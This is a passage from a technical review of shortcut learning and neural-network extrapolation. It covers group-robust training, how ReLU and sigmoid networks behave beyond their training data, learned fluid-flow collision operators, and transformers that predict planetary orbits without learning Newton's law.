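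These results are hard to reconcile with the compression account. When the shortcut is right half the time, it is worthless, and the true rule saves one bit per example, or about 16,400 bits in total. When the shortcut is right 90% of the time, the true rule saves only about 7,700 bits, yet the two-layer networks succeeded at 90%. An ideal compressor finds the best rule once that rule saves more bits than it takes to describe, but gradient descent may never find it. The failures at 50% seem to have occurred because the rule was hard to learn from scratch. Reliance on the shortcut didn't cause them, since the two-layer networks with two heads barely learned the shortcut at 50%. In an easier version of the task with integers from 0 to 10, the same type of network succeeded in every run at 50%.

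Unbalancing a dataset on this evidence would be a mistake. With stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 two-layer runs at 90% succeeded at some point, but 15 of those then fell back to near-shortcut performance. Imbalance also helped in three other tasks, but in one of them no two-layer network succeeded in more than 27% of runs, while a one-layer network succeeded in 50%.

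### A shortcut more reliable than the intended feature

Exceptions to a shortcut cannot break it if the intended feature is wrong even more often. Li (2026) works this out exactly for a linear classifier with two inputs in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*. The label Y is +1 or −1. The intended feature Z equals Y with probability (1 + γ)/2 in all conditions. The shortcut S equals Y with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ may differ between training and test. Training minimizes the logistic loss plus a penalty on large weights.

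If Z is always right and ρ is between 0 and 1 in training, the classifier gives S a positive weight, but a smaller one than it gives Z. Its answer therefore always follows Z, and it makes no errors even if S reverses in the test. A positive weight on S does not by itself show that the classifier will fail. This result depends on both features being equally simple, which the linear and slab coordinates of Shah and colleagues were not.

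If Z is noisy, the classifier follows S whenever ρ in training is greater than γ. Its test error then exceeds that of the rule that follows Z by

(γ − ρ in the test)/2.

Li simulates the case γ = 0.55 and ρ = 0.80, where feature Z is right 77.5% of the time in training and the shortcut S is right 90%. One example in ten contradicts the shortcut, but more examples only make the learner more likely to choose it. If the learner picks whichever feature makes fewer errors on the training set, it picks S with a probability of at least 54% after 100 examples and 99% after 600.

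Whether this choice does harm depends on ρ in the test data. If ρ falls to −0.30, the shortcut is wrong 65% of the time, against 22.5% for the intended feature. But if ρ falls only to 0.70, the shortcut is wrong 15% of the time and is still the better choice. The training data are the same in both cases, so an engineer cannot tell from them which to expect. An engineer needs separate evidence that the shortcut correlates with the label, that the classifier uses it, and that the classifier fails in deployment.

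### Sparse regions of a continuous target

Exceptions are straightforward to count when the answer is one of a few classes, but harder to count in regression, where the network predicts a number. In *Shortcut to Nowhere*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) study regression when an attribute of the input, such as the camera that took a photograph, correlates with the target in training but not in the test.

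The first experiment compared classification and regression on pictures of digits with coloured backgrounds. In the classification task each colour usually came with certain digits, and in the regression task it usually came with a certain range of rotation angles. The two training distributions were otherwise identical. The classifier mostly failed on any digit outside a colour's usual set, while the regression model's error grew smoothly as the angle moved away from the colour's usual range.

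They then divided the targets of four real datasets into bins and counted the training examples for each combination of bin and attribute. The table gives the average absolute error of ordinary training.

| Target and attribute | Over 100 examples | 20 to 100 | Under 20 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years, by ethnicity | 4.34 | 6.24 | 7.19 | 9.83 |
| Temperature in degrees, by camera | 2.27 | 2.94 | 4.49 | 5.22 |
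| Poverty index, by country | 0.256 | 0.335 | 0.494 | 0.744 |
| Running time of a program in milliseconds, by programming language | 165 | 269 | 530 | not measured |

The error rises steadily as examples become scarcer, but shortcuts are probably not the only reason. Rare targets also tend to be extreme, and a very old person's age may be harder to judge from a photograph whatever data the network was trained on. Xu and colleagues found that some sparse regions in the rotated-digit task had low error. The number of examples in a bin is a poor predictor of error by itself, because a network can learn about an empty bin from neighbouring bins.

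### Reweighting and group-robust training

The usual remedy is to make exceptions to the shortcut count for more. Reweighting does this by multiplying each example's loss by a weight, often the inverse of its group's size. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define a group as a combination of label and shortcut, such as water birds on land. The smallest group in their Waterbirds collection has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 1.2%. For the four groups to count equally, each of those 56 pictures needs a weight of about 21.

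Group-robust training, or group DRO (for distributionally robust optimisation), goes further and minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

worst-group loss = the largest, over all groups g, of the average loss on the examples in g.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. It requires a group label for every training example, but the trained network can make predictions without one.

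Sagawa and colleagues found that this is not enough for a large network. If the network can memorise every training example, its loss is close to zero in all groups, which leaves almost nothing for the worst-group objective to reduce. On celebrity photographs, ordinary and group-robust training both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. They then used a much stronger weight penalty or stopped training early, so that the networks could no longer fit every example. The table compares the two methods' worst-group test accuracy.

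| Data | Ordinary, standard settings | Ordinary, stopped early | Group-robust, standard settings | Group-robust, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 6.7% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | 41.1% | 25.0% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 65.7% | 66.0% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Stopping early made ordinary training worse on both image tasks, because a network that cannot fit all the training examples fits the smallest group worst. Group-robust training instead loses some average accuracy, which on Waterbirds fell from 97.3% with ordinary training at standard settings to 93.2% with group-robust training stopped early.

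Upweighting 56 images cannot make them as informative as several thousand. When a network was trained on Waterbirds with a group-robust method and a strong weight penalty, its accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points from training to test on the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point on the largest.

Another method, which takes less compute, retrains only the last layer on a dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. It relies on the earlier layers having already learned the intended feature. They may have learned it only partly, since the network in Tsoy and Konstantinov's study retained only some information about the harder feature.

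Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several such methods on small image datasets with very strong shortcuts. They stress that group labels are rarely available in practice, and that an automatic tool for finding the groups worked poorly when the rare groups were very small. The validation set also contained too few rare examples for engineers to choose training settings reliably. Many earlier evaluations avoided this problem by using validation sets with plenty of examples from every group.

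A group with no training examples has no training loss, so reweighting cannot increase its influence and the worst-group objective cannot include it. For example, if someone removes every strong storm from a weather model's training data, reweighting the remaining storms cannot restore the missing examples. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) shows that, in a simplified model with normally distributed features, ordinary training typically does worst on the groups missing from the training data.

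The regression experiments of Xu and colleagues fit this explanation. Group-robust training reduced the error in bins with fewer than 20 examples on all three datasets where they tried it, but by at most about 5%. In bins with no examples, the error went from 9.83 to 9.90 years for age, from 5.22 to 5.04 degrees for temperature and from 0.744 to 0.757 for the poverty index. The two methods that Xu and colleagues propose base the weights partly on nearby target values and similar attributes, and the better one reduced the error in the empty bins by 3% to 9%. This can work because nearby ages or temperatures look alike, which is prior knowledge about the target rather than information from the empty bins.

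Delzer and Bender describe another way to bring in outside knowledge, a method Bender helped develop. It alters training images just enough to change the network's answer, and an expert judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If only the shortcut has changed, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. Delzer and Bender say this can reduce reliance on a shortcut even when the original data contain no exceptions to it, because the altered images and the expert's labels provide them.

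## What a network computes beyond the range it was fitted on

A network produces an output for every input, including those beyond its training data, where the loss does not constrain it. The output there depends largely on the kind of units in the network. A network of ReLU units continues in a straight line, and a network of units whose outputs level off continues as a constant. Unless the true relationship has the same shape, the network's predictions there will be wrong.

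### Straight lines and plateaus

A ReLU unit with a single input x computes max(0, wx + b). Its output is zero on one side of the point x = −b/w and follows a sloped line on the other. A network with one hidden layer adds up k such units, each multiplied by an output weight, so its graph consists of straight pieces that meet at no more than k breakpoints. Past the outermost breakpoint on either side, the graph is a straight line. More layers allow more pieces, but the pieces are still straight. Training moves breakpoints to places where the data curve, but a breakpoint beyond the data would not lower the training loss.

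A sigmoid unit, 1/(1 + e^(−(wx + b))), levels off at 0 on one side and 1 on the other, and a tanh unit levels off at −1 and 1. Far enough out, every unit is nearly constant, and so is their sum. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that sigmoid and tanh networks with one input approach a constant exponentially fast in both directions. The rate depends on the weights, so a network may keep rising or falling for some distance beyond the data before it levels off.

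### A parabola fitted between −3 and 3

Suppose a ReLU network fits the curve x² almost perfectly between −3 and 3. The slope of the curve at x = 3 is 6, so the network continues roughly as 6x − 9. Its error is then

x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)²,

which grows with the square of the distance from the edge of the data.

| x | True value | Continued line | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 10.89 | 10.8 | 0.8% |
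| 6 | 36 | 27 | 25% |
| 10 | 100 | 51 | 49% |
| 200 | 40,000 | 1,191 | 97% |

The prediction is good just outside the range, so a test only slightly beyond the data would not reveal the problem. More data inside the range would not help, because the line 6x − 9 is already the extrapolation from a perfect fit there. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks with 12 hidden units on between 5 and 150 points of this curve. The error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of breakpoints in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly improved the placement of the breakpoints.

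Rocha and colleagues also compared three kinds of unit on the same curve, using networks with 64 hidden units. The ReLU network continued in a straight line. The sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, well above the value of 9 at the edge of the data. Its output is bounded but its error is not, although they describe this as a gentler failure with a bounded error. At x = 10, where the true value is 100, the sigmoid network is wrong by 77 to 80, compared with 49 for the ReLU network.

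The third network used GELU units, which are standard in transformers and resemble a smooth ReLU. A single GELU unit is flat on one side and nearly straight on the other, but fitting a parabola generally takes units that face both ways. The network's predictions grew in both directions, to about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200. Between −6 and 6, it followed the parabola more closely than the other two networks did.

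A ReLU network can extrapolate perfectly if the true function also consists of straight pieces. When Rocha and colleagues trained a ReLU network on |x| instead of x², it had almost no error outside the training range. But the training range has to include every bend. A network trained on three teeth of a sawtooth curve will not produce the fourth, although a larger ReLU network could represent the whole curve exactly.

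Pastore and Carnini (2020), in *Extrapolating from neural network models*, used the parabola to illustrate a problem in nuclear physics, where researchers use networks to predict unmeasured nuclear masses. They trained a network with eight ReLU units on x² between 0 and 1, and its predictions between 1 and 2 followed a straight line. An otherwise identical network given both x and x² as inputs extrapolated much better. Adding x² makes the target a linear function of the inputs, although it gives the network no new information.

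They also tested whether a user could detect the extrapolation from error bars. They trained 100 networks on different random subsets of the data and took the band that contained 68% of the predictions. The band widened beyond x = 1 but contained the true curve only up to about x = 1.25. Networks that all continue in straight lines can make similar predictions that are all wrong, much as the networks in Shah and colleagues' ensembles all used the same shortcut.

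For a more realistic test, Pastore and Carnini calculated nuclear binding energies from a standard formula and trained a network only on the values for nuclei that physicists have measured. An error bar based on the network's validation error was about right for nuclei within the training range but much too small for heavier isotopes of calcium and lead. The extrapolated values also changed with the starting weights and the choice of training examples, so the few accurate ones may have been right by chance.

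### Earlier findings on lines and constants

A ReLU network has a finite number of linear pieces, so it must eventually become straight in any direction, though this could happen far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it happens almost immediately outside the data. They trained networks on several curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions along directions leading away from the origin. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. For very wide two-layer networks, they also proved that the slope approaches a constant as the distance t grows, and that the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

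They also show that a wide two-layer ReLU network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough data, if the training data cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input never varied or when some inputs had only one sign. If an input never varies, the data contain no information about its effect, so no learner could recover it. Inputs of one sign would be enough for linear regression, but a ReLU network can also represent functions whose slope changes at zero, and such data do not rule those out.

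Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards the constant prediction with the lowest training loss. For squared error this is the average target, and for cross-entropy it is the share of each class in the training data. The pattern held across eight datasets, though not for inputs designed to fool the network.

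Their explanation is that each layer responds strongly to only a few patterns, which are weaker in unfamiliar inputs. The signal therefore shrinks through the later layers until the output depends mainly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant prediction, the single output that minimizes average loss on the training data.

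The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of change to the input. Xu, Zhang and colleagues followed inputs outwards in a fixed direction, so the input values kept growing. Kang and colleagues used changes such as noise and rotation, which can remove familiar patterns from a picture without making its pixel values much larger. Their theorem covers only inputs of length 1 or less. Limits on the output also matter, since a classifier's probabilities cannot exceed 1.

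A designer can make reverting to a constant safe, even though the constant is not an accurate prediction. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each answer to a ten-class image problem. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. The average reward for naming any class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network that reverts to the averages will abstain. The trained network did abstain more often as the pictures became noisier, while an ordinary classifier never did.

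### Fluid flow at new speeds

The lattice Boltzmann method simulates a fluid on a grid. In the two-dimensional version, each grid point holds nine populations of notional particles: one at rest and eight that move to neighbouring points. At every time step, the populations move and then collide. The collision brings each population closer to an equilibrium value, which depends on the density ρ and the velocity u of the fluid:

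fᵢ = wᵢ ρ (1 + 3 u·ξᵢ + (9/2)(u·ξᵢ)² − (3/2)|u|²)

Here ξᵢ is the step that population i takes on the grid and wᵢ is a fixed weight. For the population that moves straight along the flow, the part in brackets becomes 1 + 3u + 3u², where u is now the speed in grid points per time step. At a speed of 0.03, the quadratic term is 0.0027 out of 1.0927, or about 0.25%. At a speed of 1/3, it is 0.333 out of 2.333, or 14%.

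Corbetta, Gabbana and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning Lattice Boltzmann collision operators*, trained networks to replace the collision step, using a million examples they calculated from this formula. They compared four designs, all with two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. The plain network had no built-in physics beyond scaling with the density. The second had the grid's symmetry built in. It processed all eight rotations and reflections of the input, reversed them in the outputs and averaged the results. The third conserved mass and momentum exactly, because a final step corrected three of the nine populations. The fourth combined both features.

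Within the training range, the combined network was the most accurate, with errors in individual populations 10 to 100 times smaller than those of the other designs. In a simulation of decaying vortices, the plain network followed the decay for only 20 to 40 steps, while the combined network stayed close to the exact solution throughout.

Corbetta and colleagues then simulated fluid in a box with a moving lid. On a coarse grid, this required a lid speed of about 0.26, well outside the range of the training data. The combined network's predictions near the lid were wrong. The researchers then trained networks on speeds up to either 0.03 or 1/3 and tested how well each predicted the equilibrium at other speeds. The combined network had the smallest error inside its training range and the largest outside it. The researchers say the reason is unclear.

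The built-in physics did not help at new speeds. Rotating or reflecting a slow flow gives another slow flow, so the symmetry provides no information about fast ones. As Rocha and colleagues point out, a built-in symmetry guarantees correct behaviour only for the changes it covers. The conservation laws do not determine the quadratic term in the equilibrium formula either. Without that term, the formula still conserves mass and momentum and keeps the symmetry of the grid, so a network can satisfy every built-in law and still have the wrong curvature.

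At speeds below 0.03, omitting the quadratic terms changes each equilibrium value by less than 0.8% in any flow direction, so these terms also account for little of the loss. This explains the pattern only in part, because Corbetta and colleagues report the same pattern without distinguishing between the two training ranges, and the quadratic terms are substantial at speeds near 1/3.

These arguments do not explain why the combined network did worse than the others. One possible reason is a difference in how the networks compute their outputs. The network with symmetry alone ends in a softmax, which takes the exponential of nine numbers and divides each by the total. If those numbers continue as straight lines in u with the right slopes, the bracket for the population along the flow becomes

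e^(3u) / (2/3 + (e^(3u) + e^(−3u))/6),

which equals 1 + 3u + 3u² up to cubic terms. At a speed of 1/3 it gives 2.30, close to the true 2.33. Such a network would continue with nearly the right curvature because of its output layer. The correction step in the combined network could spoil this advantage, since it changes some outputs after the network has computed them.

That would not explain why the combined network also did worse than the plain one. The correction may contribute too, because it moves any error in total mass or momentum into just three populations. The test measures relative error, which magnifies mistakes in small populations. But the network with conservation alone used the same correction and did better outside the range. Repeating the experiment with the same output layer in every design and a correction spread over all nine populations would help separate these effects.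 In the meantime, the safest remedy is to train on the full range of speeds a simulation will need, which is easy when a formula supplies the data.

### Choosing the input variables

When data from the new range are unavailable, a better choice of inputs can sometimes bring new cases back inside the training range. *Nonlinear input feature reduction for data-based physical modeling* (Beneddine, 2022) gives an example in which the target depends on two inputs, q₀ and q₁, only through the combination q₀²/q₁. A network trained on the two separate inputs, each between −1 and 1, did poorly even within that range. A network of the same design given only the combination did much better, and it also made good predictions for many larger values of q₀ and q₁. For instance, q₀ = q₁ = 1.5 lies outside the training range, but the combination is 1.5, which also occurs inside it. The second network failed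 where the combination took values absent from its training data.

Physicists often know such combinations from dimensional analysis. For example, a pendulum's period divided by √(L/g) depends only on its amplitude, so a network trained on this ratio could handle new lengths but not new amplitudes. If nobody knows the right combination, Beneddine proposes searching for a product of powers of the inputs that carries as much information as possible about the target. In a test with 14 inputs, 12 of them useless, the method found q₁^3.01/q₀^5.99. This is almost exactly a power of the true combination, so it carries the same information. The data and formula were artificial, and Beneddine warns that real physical data may raise further difficulties.

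If a network would continue a curve wrongly beyond its training range, it can also help to calculate the curve and supply it as an input, as with x² for the parabola. Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to predict the motion of objects under gravity. The networks extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances when given masses, positions and velocities, but did better when the researchers also supplied the inverse-square term for each pair of objects. This requires knowing the law in advance. Pastore and Carnini add that irrelevant extra inputs can make predictions worse.

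### Predicting differences from a known case

Another approach is to predict how the answer changes from a known case. On the parabola, a network could predict the value at x = 6 by starting from the known value at x = 3 and adding the change over a step of 3. The training data include pairs of points that start at 3 and pairs that are 3 apart, but none that combine the two. The change over a step of 3 from any starting point s is

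(s + 3)² − s² = 6s + 9,

which is a straight line in s. If the network learns this line from starting points between −3 and 0, continuing it to s = 3 gives the correct change of 27. For a cubic curve the change would itself be quadratic, and a straight continuation would again be wrong.

In *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, Ousherovitch and Wang (2026) apply this idea to whole functions. Their method takes a few points from an unfamiliar function, finds the most similar function in the training set and predicts how the two differ. On functions with parameters outside the training range, it had a lower mean squared error than direct prediction. The error fell from about 120,000 to 733 for quadratics, from 0.28 to 0.051 for sine waves with a trend, from 2.86 to 1.53 for cubics and from 1.25 to 0.80 for exponentials. Giving the direct method the true parameters hardly improved its predictions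 for quadratics, so identifying the new function was not the main difficulty there.

The method works only if the training set contains changes like the one needed to reach the new case. Finding a suitable starting function can also be hard. When the method was used to predict degree-9 polynomials from lower-degree ones, the error fell from 0.58 to 0.37, but it would have been 0.05 with the correct starting function.

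### Changing the functional form

A designer can also choose units that make the network follow the target function's shape beyond the training range. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated tanh functions well if the training range was wide enough, but did not extrapolate other functions well. Two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratic functions well. Four-layer networks of the same units did not, because each extra layer raises the degree of the polynomial. The designer therefore has to know roughly what the function is to choose suitable units.

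Dakhmouche and Gorji try to avoid this requirement by summing sigmoid networks of different depths, which gives the model a more varied set of shapes. The mean squared error outside the training range fell from 1.172 to 0.082 for a sine wave and from 0.218 to 0.149 for a quadratic, but it rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076 for a tanh function, which an ordinary sigmoid network already continues correctly. On electricity data, the error fell by 23% over the shortest forecasting window and by only 1% over the longest. By their theorem, each network still approaches a constant, and so does their sum. The model can therefore improve predictions near the training data but cannot follow a growing or oscillating function indefinitely.

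## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law of gravity

Xu, Zhang and colleagues improved their networks' predictions of motion under gravity by supplying the inverse-square term as an input. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could learn the law of gravity from orbits alone. Their network predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, but when they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions did not follow Newton's law.

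The experiment tests transfer to a new task, not only to new inputs. The planets in the force test move much like those in the training data, but the network has to predict a different quantity. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), lead author Keyon Vafa compares this to the difference between Kepler and Newton. Both men's models predicted orbits very well, but Newton's ideas also worked on new tasks.

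### Ten million simulated solar systems

In each simulated system, one to ten planets orbit a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. Each planet has between a ten-millionth and a thousandth of the Sun's mass, and its average distance from the star is between 0.3 and 42 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' small pull on each other, so every planet follows an exact ellipse. They recorded the positions of the planets and the star once a week in half the systems and once every six months in the rest. They assigned each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 AU, each about 0.014 AU wide. The network treats each bin as a token, as a language model does with words or parts of words.

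The network, a transformer with 109 million parameters, learned to predict the next position from 10 million sequences totaling 20 billion tokens. On new systems, its R² was above 0.9999, so its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

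### The inductive bias probe

Accurate predictions of orbits do not show which rule the network used, so Vafa and colleagues devised a test called the inductive bias probe. The experimenter proposes a world model, which assigns a state to every input, and creates many small tasks whose answers depend only on that state. For each task, the experimenter fine-tunes a copy of the network (trains it further on a few examples) and examines its answers to other inputs.

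A simple case is a marker that moves along a row of five squares, starting from the first. The network receives only the moves: left, right or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both put the marker on the second square, so they have the same state. In each task, every square gets a random label, 0 or 1, and the network trains on 100 labelled sequences. If it generalises by square, it will give those two sequences the same answer in every task, and it will often give different answers to sequences that end on different squares. Two scores measure this:

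R-IB = probability of the same answer, given the same state

D-IB = 1 − probability of the same answer, given different states

R-IB stands for the inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB for the inductive bias towards distinguishing state. Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that gave every input the same answer would have a perfect R-IB but fail on D-IB. With five squares, a transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, even though its top prediction was always a legal move. Scores were better for shorter rows.

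When the answers are continuous, the probe measures how well the answer to one input predicts the answer to another:

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −(the minimum over h of the average over tasks D of loss(h(m_D(xᵢ)), m_D(xⱼ)))

Here m_D is the network after fine-tuning on task D, and h is any function from a family the experimenter allows. For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues allowed only h(y) = y and used squared error, so I is minus the average squared difference between the two answers. They ran 100 tasks of 100 examples each. The correct answers in each task were a linear function of the state, which has six numbers: two masses, two coordinates of relative position and two of relative velocity.

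They made the same calculation for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as its input. The two sets of values would have matched if the network generalised from the state as the oracle does, but they did not. The network gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

### Five wrong laws of gravity

Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass m and a star of mass M at distance r as F = GmM/r², where G is the gravitational constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the eight planets of the real solar system, giving it the true force vector for 1% of the observations. It predicted the forces for the other observations poorly, whereas an oracle that used the forces at the two most similar labelled states predicted them well.

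They also fine-tuned the network to predict the magnitude of the force in 10,000 systems with one planet each. To find out what law the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search found Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples they tried, but it found a different formula each time from the network's predictions. In these formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses.

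| Sample | Formula proportional to the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. This seems too strong, because the samples are random draws of 1,000 points from the same test set, with predictions from the same fine-tuned network. A single function is unlikely to follow different laws on such samples. More likely, no short formula fits its predictions, and the search returns a different poor fit each time. Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance, and their values always lie between 0.54 and 1, so they are not far from constant. The experiment does show that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law in any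 sample.

The fine-tuning loss may have contributed. Across the simulated systems, 1/r² varies by a factor of about 20,000, the planet's mass by 10,000 and the star's mass by 10, so the largest forces can be about two billion times the smallest. The squared error therefore depends almost entirely on heavy planets close to their stars. The oracle avoids this problem because it looks up similar cases instead of minimising a loss.

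A smaller experiment tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each received 450 positions from an orbit and the force at 10 of them, but the prompt did not say that these numbers were forces. Most of the force predictions for the other positions were poor. Their training data covered Newton's law, so the models must have failed to recognise that it applied or to apply it accurately.

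### Information missing from the orbits

Part of the failure may be due to the data. The argument that follows is a derivation from the design of the simulation, not a point that Vafa and colleagues make. A planet's acceleration is the force divided by its mass:

a = (GmM/r²)/m = GM/r²

The planet's own mass cancels, so a light planet and a heavy one that start from the same place with the same velocity follow the same path. In a real solar system, a planet's mass also affects the orbits of other planets, but the simulation omits this. A planet also makes its star wobble slightly. A planet like Jupiter, with a thousandth of its star's mass and an orbit of 5.2 AU, would move the star about 0.005 AU from their common centre, a third of a bin, and most of the simulated planets are far lighter. The coordinates therefore contain almost no information about a planet's mass, which is needed for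 the force law, and more orbits of the same kind would not help.

The comparison with the oracle is uneven because the oracle receives the masses. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two labelled observations from each test system in the fine-tuning data. The masses are constant within a system, so one known force F₀ at distance r₀ determines all the others through F = F₀(r₀/r)². But the network's input at prediction time does not include these labels, so to use them it would have to memorise a separate constant for each of 1,000 test systems.

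The network's failure to recover how force depends on distance needs a different explanation, because the orbits contain that information. At the simulation's average eccentricity, about 0.22, a planet's greatest distance from its star is 1.57 times its smallest, and its acceleration is 2.5 times as strong at the nearest point as at the farthest. In the test on the real solar system, Vafa and colleagues divided each planet's forces by the largest force in its orbit. The masses and G then cancel, leaving only (r_min/r)², where r_min is the planet's smallest distance from the Sun, and a direction towards the Sun. Both follow from the input coordinates, yet the network predicted them poorly.

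As a further control, Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on 10 million systems of two bodies with similar masses. Because the masses are similar, both bodies move visibly around their common centre. The ratio of their distances from it gives the ratio of their masses, and their relative acceleration gives the total mass. The probe results were nearly the same as before, and symbolic regression found a force proportional to m₁/exp(r). This formula is still wrong, although it does at least decrease with distance and depend on one of the masses.

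Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, also used two bodies of comparable mass, with 100,000 training trajectories. They fine-tuned several networks on 25 labelled forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The plain network averaged 0.337 over 16 test cases, and the best of nine versions reached 0.544. That version used positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its internal representation of a body would change from one time step to the next. Christou and colleagues note that the direction of the force at a given position does not depend on mass, so missing masses cannot explain these errors. However, the stars in this test were about 100 times heavier than any in the original training data, and the comparison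 used only one training run per network.

More accurate forecasts did not come with a better internal representation of the forces. Christou and colleagues gave one network an extra component that computes each body's motion from the relative positions and motions of the others. This reduced its forecasting error from 0.203 to 0.063 AU². They then used a linear function to predict acceleration from the internal values of both networks. For each network, the error was about 99% of the error from always predicting zero.

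### Othello boards with the same legal moves

The board game Othello shows more clearly what a network learns instead of the full state. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on 20 million games, each recorded as a list of moves. The state is the board those moves produce. The transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9% of the time, but on the probe it scored only 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB. An untrained transformer fine-tuned on the same tasks scored about the same on R-IB (0.71) and higher on D-IB (0.84).

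They then divided pairs of different boards into those with the same legal next moves and those with different ones. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the others, so it was more likely to treat two boards alike if they had the same legal moves. The other four types of network showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the colour of some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

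The training loss probably explains this. At each step it measures only how well the network predicts the next move, so confusing two boards that allow the same moves raises the loss little. The difference between the boards may affect later moves, so the game records do contain information about it, but the network can achieve a low loss at that step without representing it.

Training on games still helped with other tasks. When fine-tuned to tell which player had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. The network had therefore learned much about the board, even though it did not generalise strictly by board position.

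### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure on orbits to the way the network represents space and time. The transformer starts with a random list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, for each bin. The embeddings of neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those of distant ones, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. After training, the linear function of the embeddings that best matched the true coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86. In this learned map, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds of points. Liu and colleagues argue that a network cannot compute an inverse-square force without accurate distances.

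This may overstate the problem. The measurement covers only linear functions of the embeddings, which are the first stage of the network. Since the network predicted positions very accurately, it must have represented them more precisely at some later stage.

In smaller experiments with sine waves, the map improved with more data and fewer bins. The error 1 − R² was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. With twice as many bins, an equally good map therefore requires about 2.2 times as much training data.

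Continuous coordinates avoid the problem, because nearby positions are then nearby numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried them and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues suggest that this was because small errors build up in long forecasts, where the network uses its own predictions as inputs, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu's group added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every training set size.

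Whether these networks represented forces depended mainly on the context length, the number of past positions they received. Liu and colleagues measured how well a linear function of each network's internal values could recover either the force or the parameters of the orbit's ellipse.

| Context length | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
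| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The equation of motion suggests why. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

A network that receives only two positions has to compute the acceleration a(t) from the planet's current position. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it. Fitting a curve to many points is also less sensitive to noise, so long forecasts are more accurate.

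Ellipse fitting is a shortcut here because every training orbit is an exact ellipse, but a planet disturbed by another planet would not follow one. If the network of Vafa and colleagues did something similar, it learned an easier rule instead of the force law, even though the orbits contained enough information to determine how force depends on distance. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based networks would handle unfamiliar situations better, but their evidence is that a linear function can recover the force from the network's internal values. This does not show that the network would transfer to a new task.

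The short context is a form of prior knowledge. It works because the designers know that the next position depends only on the current position and velocity. Similarly, the designers of Yang and colleagues' recursive network knew which text it could ignore. Vafa and colleagues mention a stronger version of this approach: other researchers recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data using a network with his laws of motion built in.

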